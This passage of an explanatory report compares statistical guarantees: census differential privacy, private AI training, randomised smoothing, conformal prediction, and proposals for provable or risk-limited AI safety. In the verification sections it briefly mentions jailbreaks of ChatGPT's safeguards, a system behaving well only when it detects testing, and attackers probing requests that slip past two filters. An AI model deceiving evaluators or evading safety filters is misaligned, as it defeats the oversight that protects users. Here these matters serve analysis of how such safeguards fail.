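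The delay drew in people who had no stake in the argument over ε. On 4 September The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to ask Lutnick to resolve it. The signatories included the national associations of home builders, counties and business economists. In PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, five professional associations had already called on the Department to rescind the order or, failing that, to publish an implementation plan and invite comments before changing any product. According to Brookings' *What’s the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked federal agencies whether they had enough technical evidence for the policy and had consulted experts.

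Dwork and her co-signers also accuse the Department of bypassing legally required procedures. But Jarosz and colleagues, who also oppose the order, describe such orders as internal directives that don't need a public comment period. The complaint about process is therefore easier to defend as a call for good practice than as a legal claim. Title 13 may support a stronger legal claim if a coarsened table exposes someone's answers, because the order states that it does not override any statute.

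### Why the policy was reversed

Technical complaints about the 2020 tables were often justified, but they do not explain an order this broad. Many critics had judged the new method worse than swapping, which the order also bans. If the Department had only wanted more accurate census tables, it could have told the Bureau to raise ε, add town populations to the invariants or improve the post-processing. APDU notes that some critics of the 2020 method have since expressed concern about the ban. But their earlier complaints helped bring it about by leaving differential privacy with few supporters among data users.

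The Bureau's poor explanations left many users feeling misled about both the old data and the new. This made a claim about a secret algorithm easier to believe, even though the secret method had been swapping, which the Bureau used for the old data.

Hart adds that Bureau staff had long presented ε as a technical matter when it was a policy choice about acceptable risk. Some Bureau documents did call it a policy choice, but a committee of career officials made that choice. Political appointees could then argue that the decision belonged to them. That argument supports letting appointees set a higher ε or a minimum standard of accuracy. It gives much less support to letting them decide which statistical techniques staff may use, an objection several people in the August audience raised.

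Partisan interest best explains the timing. The order came eight months after Banks's letter, under a budget director whose former group had campaigned against differential privacy. Bureau officials said OMB had repeatedly raised concerns about noise. Dwork and her co-signers also trace the ban to Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. This evidence is circumstantial, since the order mentions neither citizenship nor House seats, and the under secretary best placed to explain the Department's motives did not attend the August session.

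Partisan interest does not explain everything in the order either. No party gains from coarser counts of brewery workers, for example. The officials may have wanted a rule that was easy to state and so banned a whole category of methods without working out what each one did.

The Department didn't need Congress or a court to impose the ban, so a future commerce secretary could withdraw it just as quickly. But the Bureau plans to make its decisions about the 2030 census in 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029.

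## Statistical guarantees for AI models and who pays for them

The Commerce Department's ban covers only the products of two statistical agencies, so hospitals and technology companies can still use differential privacy to train AI models. Developers can also choose guarantees that limit other kinds of failure. Randomised smoothing protects a model's answers against small changes to its input, and conformal prediction limits how often a list of possible answers leaves out the right one.

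| Guarantee | What it limits | Whom the limit covers | Number someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | How much one training example can change the model | Every example | ε |
| Randomised smoothing | How far an input can change before the answer might change | Each input separately | Noise level, σ |
| Conformal prediction | How often a set of answers misses the right one | The population on average | Miss rate, α |

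All three can cost some groups more than others, as the census noise did, but the causes are only partly the same.

### Clipping and noise in training

A model learns by adjusting its parameters in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, a list of the parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example. Ordinary training moves the parameters by the average gradient. The usual private method, called DP-SGD, changes this in two ways. It clips every gradient longer than a limit C down to length C, so that no example can have a large influence, and it adds bell-curve noise to the sum. With parameters θ, step size η and B examples in the batch, the update is

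θ_new = θ − (η/B) · ( Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ).

The noise has a standard deviation of σ times C. Accounting rules like those for the census give one ε and one δ for the whole training run. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives the rough rule ε ≈ B√T/(σN) for T steps with batch size B on data from N people. If ε, B and T are fixed, a hospital with half as many patients needs about twice as much noise.

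The guarantee covers only the data used in the private training steps. Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained on public data and apply DP-SGD only when adapting it to their own data. The guarantee then doesn't protect the original training data.

### Why small groups lose more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one test, they trained a model to read handwritten digits using only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, the model read 97 percent of the 8s and 99 percent of the 2s correctly. With differentially private training at an ε of 6.23, it read 77 percent of the 8s and 98 percent of the 2s correctly.

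Clipping and noise each reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93 percent when used alone, and the larger drop came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were long because the model had not yet learned to recognize them well. After 60 passes through the data, their average gradient still had a length of 110, and clipping cut it to 1, which made the noise nearly as large as the gradient.

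The researchers found the same pattern in photographs of faces, where the private model lost more accuracy on darker-skinned people, who appeared in 500 of the 30,000 training images, than on lighter-skinned people. Group size did not explain everything, since the private model still did well on reptiles, a fairly small class, in a test on animal photographs.

Later work explains such exceptions. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, prove an upper limit on the error that privacy noise adds for each group in a simple image classifier. The limit is proportional to

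1 / (share of the data × clipping factor × feature strength relative to the noise).

If two groups are otherwise alike but one supplies a tenth as much data, its limit is ten times as high. A large group can also do badly if clipping removes more of its gradients or if its distinguishing features are faint. The same applies within a group. In Xu and Chen's tests, most of the digits the private model misread were badly written.

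The census had a similar problem with small counts, but it did not need clipping because each person adds only one to a count. The closest equivalent was the rule against negative numbers, which also biased the figures for small groups but was not needed for privacy. DP-SGD needs some limit on each example's influence, so this source of unequal accuracy is harder to remove.

### Attempts to reduce the gap

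One proposed remedy was to choose training settings, such as the step size, for the private model instead of copying them from an ordinary one. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets with ε at 5. With copied settings, private training lowered overall accuracy on all six and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Choosing new settings improved overall accuracy on all six but narrowed the gap on only three. A version of DP-SGD designed to treat groups more evenly did not reliably help either.

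The results also depended on how the researchers measured the gap. On one dataset for predicting income, private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy, but not in how well the model ranked high earners above low earners.

Searching for good settings can reveal something about the training data, so it weakens the guarantee unless developers count the search against the privacy budget. The Census Bureau avoided this by tuning its system on the 2010 census. A hospital may not have an earlier dataset similar enough to do the same.

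Starting from a pretrained model has worked better. Berrada and colleagues pretrained a model on everyday photographs and then adapted it privately to chest X-rays. On one dataset, with ε at 8, the model had an 89.2% chance of ranking a random patient with a condition above one without it, compared with 90.0% without privacy and 50% for guessing. The gaps between groups were no larger overall with privacy.

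Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) show in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* how much the trade-off depends on the starting model. They used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets and measured results by sex and by three age bands. The table gives averages over the datasets with ε at 1 or below. The last column compares the worst-scoring group's results with and without privacy.

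| Starting model | Overall score | Worst group's score | Points the worst group lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled chest X-rays | 82.1 | 78.2 | 5.9 |
| Trained on the same X-rays with DP-SGD | 77.2 | 69.7 | 9.3 |
| Trained on everyday images without labels | 73.2 | 66.3 | 15.6 |
| Trained on labelled everyday images | 66.8 | 61.3 | 17.7 |
| No earlier training | 52.1 | 49.8 | 11.4 |

The models usually performed worst for patients aged 70 or over. The model with no earlier training had the smallest gap between age bands, but only because it was close to guessing for everyone. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) similarly reports that a general fall in accuracy improved the fairness figures. The gap between groups is therefore of little use without the accuracy for each group.

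Privacy also reduced performance more on small datasets. The model first trained on labelled everyday images lost 29 points on the dataset with only 12,000 training X-rays and 13 to 17 points on the four larger ones. A small clinic, like a small town in the census, therefore stands to lose more from privacy protection.

The best starting model in the table also shifts some of the burden to other people, because it was trained on 153,255 X-rays of patients whose records had no formal protection. Protecting those patients too, with an ε of about 8, lowered the final scores by about 5 points. Pretraining on everyday photographs avoids that problem, but photographs resemble X-rays less, and Xu and Chen found that pretraining helps less as the pretraining data and the private data become less alike. In one of their tests, rotating the private images by 67.5 degrees reduced a pretrained model's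 accuracy from 91 to 37 percent.

### Who gains from the protection

The groups that lose the most accuracy may also need the protection most. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that try to infer whether a patient's record was in a model's training data. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, a successful attack reveals that someone has cancer. On average the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a few patients they succeeded almost every time.

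Under-represented patients were often more exposed. In one set of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1 percent of records as in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31 percent more common. Differential privacy reduced the risk for everyone.

The census reconstruction attack also most exposed people who differed from most of their neighbours. It is hard to describe private training simply as unfair to minorities, because it may give them less accurate diagnoses but also protect them from attacks that rarely work on anyone else. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how likely an attack is and how much a missed diagnosis would matter.

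The unit of protection matters too. Knolle and colleagues' models limited the influence of each record, but many patients had several. With ε at 1, attacks on some of these patients succeeded more often than the limit for a single record would allow. The guarantee still held, because it covered each record separately rather than all of a patient's records together.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that was then the largest openly available model trained from the start with differential privacy. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's ε is at most 2.0 and its δ is about one in ten billion.

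Those numbers apply to a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not to a person or a document. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Because ε is multiplied by the number of copies, seven copies of a sequence have an ε of 14. The guarantee then limits their effect on the probability of an output to a factor of about 1.2 million, compared with 7.4 for one copy, and δ grows as well. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), says that protecting each user would be better where developers can tell whose data are whose.

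Google gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages and found none that it could complete from memory. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appear at least five times in a large public text collection, and VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained on the same mix of data without differential privacy, completed 10.9 percent. Both VaultGemma results are consistent with its guarantee, which is weaker for repeated text. But someone who heard only that the model had an ε of 2 might not expect it to reproduce any text from memory.

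The protection made the model much less capable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easier school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

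Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 had a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

Factual knowledge suffered in particular. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims. On science topics, 39.5 percent of the claims made by VaultGemma, the private model, were correct, compared with 50.3 percent for Gemma 2 2B. A version of GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, even though it predates the reference articles. VaultGemma also made up false statements rather than simply leaving out what it had failed to learn.

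In another experiment, they taught a small model invented facts. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε at 13 or below it learned none, even with 60 appearances. These thresholds do not apply directly to VaultGemma, which averaged over about 518,000 sequences at each step and so needed far less noise per sequence. But noise of a fixed size still affects rare facts in a language model more than common ones, as it does small groups in a census table, because there are fewer examples to offset it. This may most affect people who ask about little-known places or rare diseases. Google's report does not measure such differences.

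Fine-tuning an ordinary language model with differential privacy can also make it much less accurate. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model correctly sorted 90.1 percent of news stories by topic after ordinary training and 75.3 percent after private training with ε at 3. Raising ε to 8 considerably weakened the privacy guarantee but recovered less than two points.

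### Randomised smoothing

An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing sets a proven limit below which no alteration can have that effect. The program makes many copies of the image, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classifies each copy. It then gives the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p of more than one half, no alteration smaller than

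R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90 percent of the noisy copies get the same answer. Then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1, so an attacker could change every value by about three of the usual 255 brightness steps without changing the answer. If only 60 percent of the copies agree, R falls to 0.13. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) explains that the certificate holds only with high probability, because the program estimates p from a sample.

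The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. It also doesn't cover changes that add up to more than R, such as rotating the image or covering part of it.

The developer has to choose σ, the amount of noise. More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that accuracy became more unequal between classes as σ rose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found high error rates for cats and dogs and relatively low ones for cars and ships, both on ordinary images and under attack.

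CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so differences in class size cannot be the cause. A made-up example shows another way noise can favour some classes. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the right answer is A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. After smoothing with σ = 1, a classifier that was always right still outputs A on most of that interval. At σ = 1.4, it outputs A on slightly less than half of the interval. At σ = 1.5, it never outputs A, because even at the centre more than half of the noisy copies land outside the interval. At all three noise levels, it still classifies every B input correctly.

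TopDown had a similar effect on small groups in the census, but that loss depended mainly on a group's size and where its members lived. Here the loss depends on how much an image in a class can change before another answer becomes correct, so collecting more photographs of cats might not help much if cats still look like dogs.

Developers can direct the protection to classes where mistakes are most serious. The training method in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) improved certified protection for chosen classes by about 20 percent over the best standard method, without lowering overall certified accuracy. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) instead aims to help the worst-performing class, and proves the first limit on that class's error for smoothed models. Someone still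 has to define the classes. The CIFAR-10 photographs used in these tests are of animals and vehicles, so the results do not show which groups of people would lose accuracy in a medical system, for example.

Combining smoothing with private training could create another conflict. Xu and Chen prove that the limit on a model's error under attack rises as more privacy noise is added during training. Protecting the people in the training data may therefore leave the model's users more open to manipulation.

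### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with almost any model and replaces its single answer with a set of possible answers. A system for skin diseases might list three diagnoses instead of one. The guarantee is

P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

If the developer sets α to 0.1, the set contains the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. This percentage is called coverage.

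To build the sets, the developer sets aside n calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used to train the model. Each case gets a score for how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability it assigned to the right answer. The threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be at or below the threshold. With 99 calibration cases and α at 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score.

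The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others. The score for the right diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee may fail if the population changes, for example when a hospital trains its system on adults and then uses it for children.

This is an average guarantee. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 92.2 percent of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, but for only 70 percent of everyone else. The overall figure is

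0.9 × 92.2% + 0.1 × 70% = 90%.

The system meets its target on average, but patients in the smaller group are almost four times as likely to get a set of diagnoses that omits the right one. Dwork and colleagues rejected this kind of average guarantee when they defined differential privacy.

Coverage is uneven because the same threshold is used for everyone and mostly reflects the larger group, not because of added noise. If the model is less sure of the right answer for the smaller group, more of that group's scores will be above the threshold. The Census Bureau's accuracy target, which focused on the largest group in each area, had a similar weakness.

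### Equal coverage and its effects

A developer can set a separate threshold for each group, which gives every group its own 90 percent guarantee. But each group then needs enough calibration cases. The table shows the coverage that different numbers of calibration cases give when α is 0.1. Coverage varies even for the same number of cases because the threshold depends on which cases are sampled.

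| Calibration cases in the group | Threshold | Standard deviation of the group's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None, so the set must list every possible answer | 0 |
| 9 | The highest score | 9 percentage points |
| 99 | The 90th score | 3 percentage points |
| 999 | The 900th score | 1 percentage point |

With 99 calibration cases, a group's coverage will be below 87 percent about one time in six. Dividing patients by two sexes, five age bands and six racial groups gives 60 groups, and collecting 999 cases for each would take almost 60,000 in total. The developer must also record each patient's group, which some patients may not want to reveal.

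Small numbers are a problem here, as they were in the census. A hospital can sometimes solve this by collecting more cases, whereas a reservation with 50 residents cannot add people to make its count more reliable.

Equal coverage may not help groups equally. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which people classified images, biographies and recordings of speech, either alone or with a model's prediction sets. The sets usually improved their answers, but for images and biographies the improvement was larger for some of the groups being judged than for others. Using a separate threshold for each group equalised coverage but made the improvement more unequal. It also created a noticeable gap in the speech task, where the ordinary sets had caused none.

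The likely reason is that reaching 90 percent coverage for a group for which the model is less accurate requires larger sets of possible answers, and larger sets give a person less help in choosing one. Differential privacy had a comparable result in the census, where everyone received the same ε but the accuracy of the tables varied.

Equal coverage could still be the right aim for some uses. These experiments measured how often people chose the right answer, which is what matters if a doctor uses the list to make a quick diagnosis. But if the doctor uses it to rule out diseases, leaving out the right one could be far more dangerous than listing too many, so a patient in the smaller group would have good reason to prefer the longer list.

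## Proofs and numerical risk limits for AI systems

Differentially private training, randomised smoothing and conformal prediction do not limit the damage an AI system might do once it acts in the world. Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that a system will follow a safety rule, while others want a numerical limit on the probability of harm. Both are still proposals for general-purpose AI.

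| Guarantee | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Differentially private training | In use, for example in VaultGemma |
| Randomised smoothing and conformal prediction | Available to developers, though the evidence above comes from research tests |
| Proofs that software matches its specification | In use for some critical software, rare elsewhere |
| Proofs about what an AI system will cause in the physical world | Proposed |
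| Numerical limits on the probability of a disaster | In force for aircraft and nuclear plants, proposed for advanced AI |

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that others can check.

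Suppose an AI system plans how much electricity each power station should produce over the next hour. The world model gives the range of possible demand and describes how the power lines respond. The specification requires the probability of an overloaded line to stay below one in a million. The verifier either proves that the plan meets this limit or rejects it, in which case a simpler controller takes over. Because the verifier checks the plan itself, nobody needs to understand how the AI system works internally.

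The authors think testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months. Testers may also miss a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

A proof, however, applies to the world model and not directly to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most q, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 0.1 percent, this lower bound is 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000.

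Someone has to estimate q, because a proof can't provide it. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee is about a procedure that the Census Bureau runs itself, using noise from a distribution the Bureau chooses. A guarantee about a power grid also depends on weather, equipment and people that nobody controls.

### The British programme

The largest test of the idea was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. It began in mid-2024 with David Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would check other systems' outputs, and try it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. In April 2025, nine British research teams received funding to develop quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers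 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA then dropped much of the plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The money went to software tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

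ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, though the first-round projects continue. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replaced Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027.

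In early December 2026, the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It described the programme's demonstrations as future work and reported none as finished. One first-round team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, but was still working with companies to build and test a product.

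The funding notice for the cybersecurity projects, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, includes the question "what are the most ambitious, security-critical systems we can verify today?" The programme therefore treats what current methods can verify as an open question, even for software. ARIA changed course because AI advanced faster than it had expected, not because an attempt at a physical guarantee had failed. But the change leaves the more ambitious part of the 2024 proposal largely untested.

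### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal guarantees about the physical world will not work in the near term. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs would not make the landing software fail. Their guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

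His second example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that the machine can never produce anything harmful, the verifier would need a model of what any DNA sequence could do to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The model would also need accurate starting data, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain.

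Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model can leave out most details if it never underestimates the danger. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. She also suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone, so simulating a human body would be unnecessary.

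This answers Dickson's claim that only a complete simulation would do, but Ammann acknowledges that her check would also reject some useful gene therapies because the model is cautious. Patients who need those therapies would go without them, and the proof would not show whether the extra safety was worth that loss to them. The check also would not cover another danger that Dickson mentions, in which someone inserts a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

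It is also unclear whether anyone could build the check. Ammann calls her wider plan for biological defence too hard for current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is much more pessimistic. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares what such proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to think that anyone can build cautious models that are still informative.

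A narrower specification would avoid most of the biological modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dickson attacked a much broader goal. A machine that blocks every sequence on a list needs no model of the human body, but it gives no protection against a new virus that isn't on the list. Experts would have to decide which sequences to list and how close a match must be to be blocked.

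Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. This is unfair to the 2024 paper, under which a proved upper limit on the probability of failure is enough. His main objection still applies, because such a limit also requires a reliable world model.

Ammann's other safeguard is a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to a backup controller if they differ. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. The same critic who called the cautious models risible still thinks a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. A monitor is most useful where the system can return to a safe state, as a power grid often can. It could not undo the release of a virus.

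The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, but she sees better prospects in power grids and supply chains. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verifying software. The two sides mainly disagree about physical systems that are too complicated for today's methods but simpler than a human body or a conversation.

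### Cheaper proofs and the choice of specification

Proving properties of software used to be extremely slow. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

AI now does part of this work. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary AI models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. In 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, the compression software on almost every computer, into Lean. The team also proved that compressing and then decompressing a file always returns the original data.

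When an AI finds such a proof, a much simpler program checks every step and rejects the proof if the AI has made a mistake or tried a trick. People therefore have to trust only the checking program, not the AI, but they also have to know what the proof establishes.

The zlib result shows how much can depend on the specification. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the rule that the team proved. The rule does not cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor did not produce. AI could help by suggesting cases that a specification misses, but people would still have to judge which of them should count as failures.

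Engineers who write a software specification often know what the program is for. Writing a specification is harder when the people affected want different things. In the earlier power grid example, operators could reduce the risk of a blackout by keeping more power stations running, but this would raise everyone's bills. A proof can show that a plan keeps the risk below one in a million, but not that one in a million is the right limit.

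Dalrymple and colleagues write that a specification should "ideally" reflect risk limits set by collective deliberation. Ammann lists how to make such choices legitimate as one of the programme's open problems. The Census Bureau's committee faced the same kind of choice when it set ε. Proofs that take less work to produce do not make that choice easier, though they would let a committee compare the consequences of several limits before it decides.

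### Limits on the probability of harm

A regulator can set a limit on risk without requiring a proof. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) defines these limits by the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use such limits, in different units.

| Unit | Example |
|---|---|
| Per hour of use | In US aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour |
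| Per plant per year | In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million |
| Events of a given size per year | Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for AI, with separate limits for smaller and larger disasters |

The unit of a risk limit matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a rule allows an assistant to fail on 0.1 percent of requests. This protects someone who makes one request, but if people send the assistant 10 million requests a day, it can fail 10,000 times a day and still comply. A limit on the total number of failures per year would protect society as a whole, and it would require a lower failure rate as more people used the assistant.

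AI developers usually set capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). If a model becomes able to give substantial help with a cyberattack, for example, the developer adds safeguards. Such a threshold does not specify how likely an attack is or how much harm the developer would accept.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance. The developer promises to reduce risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, but leaves those words vague. The assessment recommends setting a maximum risk for each kind of danger, ideally stated as a probability and a severity, with severity measured in terms such as deaths or economic damage.

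Many developers also measure only the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every release passed. The census dispute also depended on the baseline, but the problem there was that the old errors were secret, not that the baseline kept changing.

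A numerical limit is only useful if someone can estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues list historical data, models and expert judgement as sources for such estimates. Testing works for common failures but not for very rare ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion limit, engineers would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

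Engineers can instead estimate the risk from a system's parts. Suppose an AI service has two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But if a tenth of the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second, both will miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Attackers look for requests that get past both filters, so independence is a risky assumption for AI.

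Regulators may have little more than expert judgement to go on for disasters that have never happened. A developer could then appear to meet an exact limit because its experts were optimistic. The number would still be useful for making the experts state their assumptions, but it would not be a mathematical guarantee.

### Equal risk and unequal evidence

Even where testing works, a numerical limit can favour groups with more data. Suppose a rule allows a company to offer an AI medical assistant in a language only if tests show, with 95 percent confidence, that it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 0.1 percent of conversations. The tests use a random sample of realistic conversations.

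If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For small p, that gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Suppose that the assistant's true failure rate is one in 100,000 in both a majority and a minority language, and that no failure appears in either set of tests.

| | Majority language | Minority language |
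|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Tests without a failure | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Allowed under the rule | Yes | No |

The assistant is equally safe in both languages, but only speakers of the majority language are allowed to use it, because the company has too little evidence to show that the minority-language version is safe.

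In the 2024 proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the same formula, a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of passing this test, and the correct upper bound at 95 percent confidence is three failures per million miles.

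To pass, the minority version needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,750 with one. Even a reasonably safe system may not pass at the first attempt. An assistant that fails in 0.05 percent of conversations, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure.

The company could combine the two sets of tests. With 31,000 tests and no failures, the overall bound is just under 0.01 percent, so both versions would pass. But the guarantee would cover only the average failure rate across all conversations. Suppose 1 in 31 conversations takes place in the minority language, and the assistant fails in 2 percent of those and 0.01 percent of the others. The overall failure rate is about 0.07 percent, which is within the limit, although speakers of the minority language face 20 times the permitted risk.

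Translating tests from the majority language would provide more cases, but the translated cases might miss how speakers of the other language describe their symptoms. Collecting 2,000 more real test cases would be better, and a large company could probably afford it.

Stricter limits make the gap harder to close. A limit of one in a million would require about 3 million tests without a failure in each language. Speakers of a small language might have fewer conversations than that with the assistant in a year. The regulator would then have to accept weaker evidence for that language or make its speakers wait for a system that may be just as safe for them as for everyone else.

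## Procedures for introducing a contested guarantee

If speakers of a small language must wait for an AI medical assistant, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the people waiting need a way to challenge that decision. The Census Bureau faced a similar problem and tried some of the procedures that might have helped, but often late or only in part.

| Procedure | What the Bureau did | What happened |
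|---|---|---|
| Separate policy decisions from technical ones | One committee of career officials made both | Political appointees could argue that the decision belonged to them |
| Publish the old method's errors first | It kept the errors from swapping secret | Users judged the new tables against figures of unknown accuracy |
| Disclose the settings clearly | It published the code and ε, but margins of error came years later | Specialists could check the guarantee, but planners could not judge a count |
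| Set error targets for named groups | It set one for the largest racial or ethnic group in each area | Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people |
| Let outsiders test the method | It released demonstration data | Users found real faults but could not separate new errors from old ones |
| Offer a timely appeal | It took comments, and its own committee decided | Courts found one lawsuit premature and another too late |
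| Schedule a review | It revised the settings several times before release | The Commerce Department later banned the whole method |

### Policy decisions and technical ones

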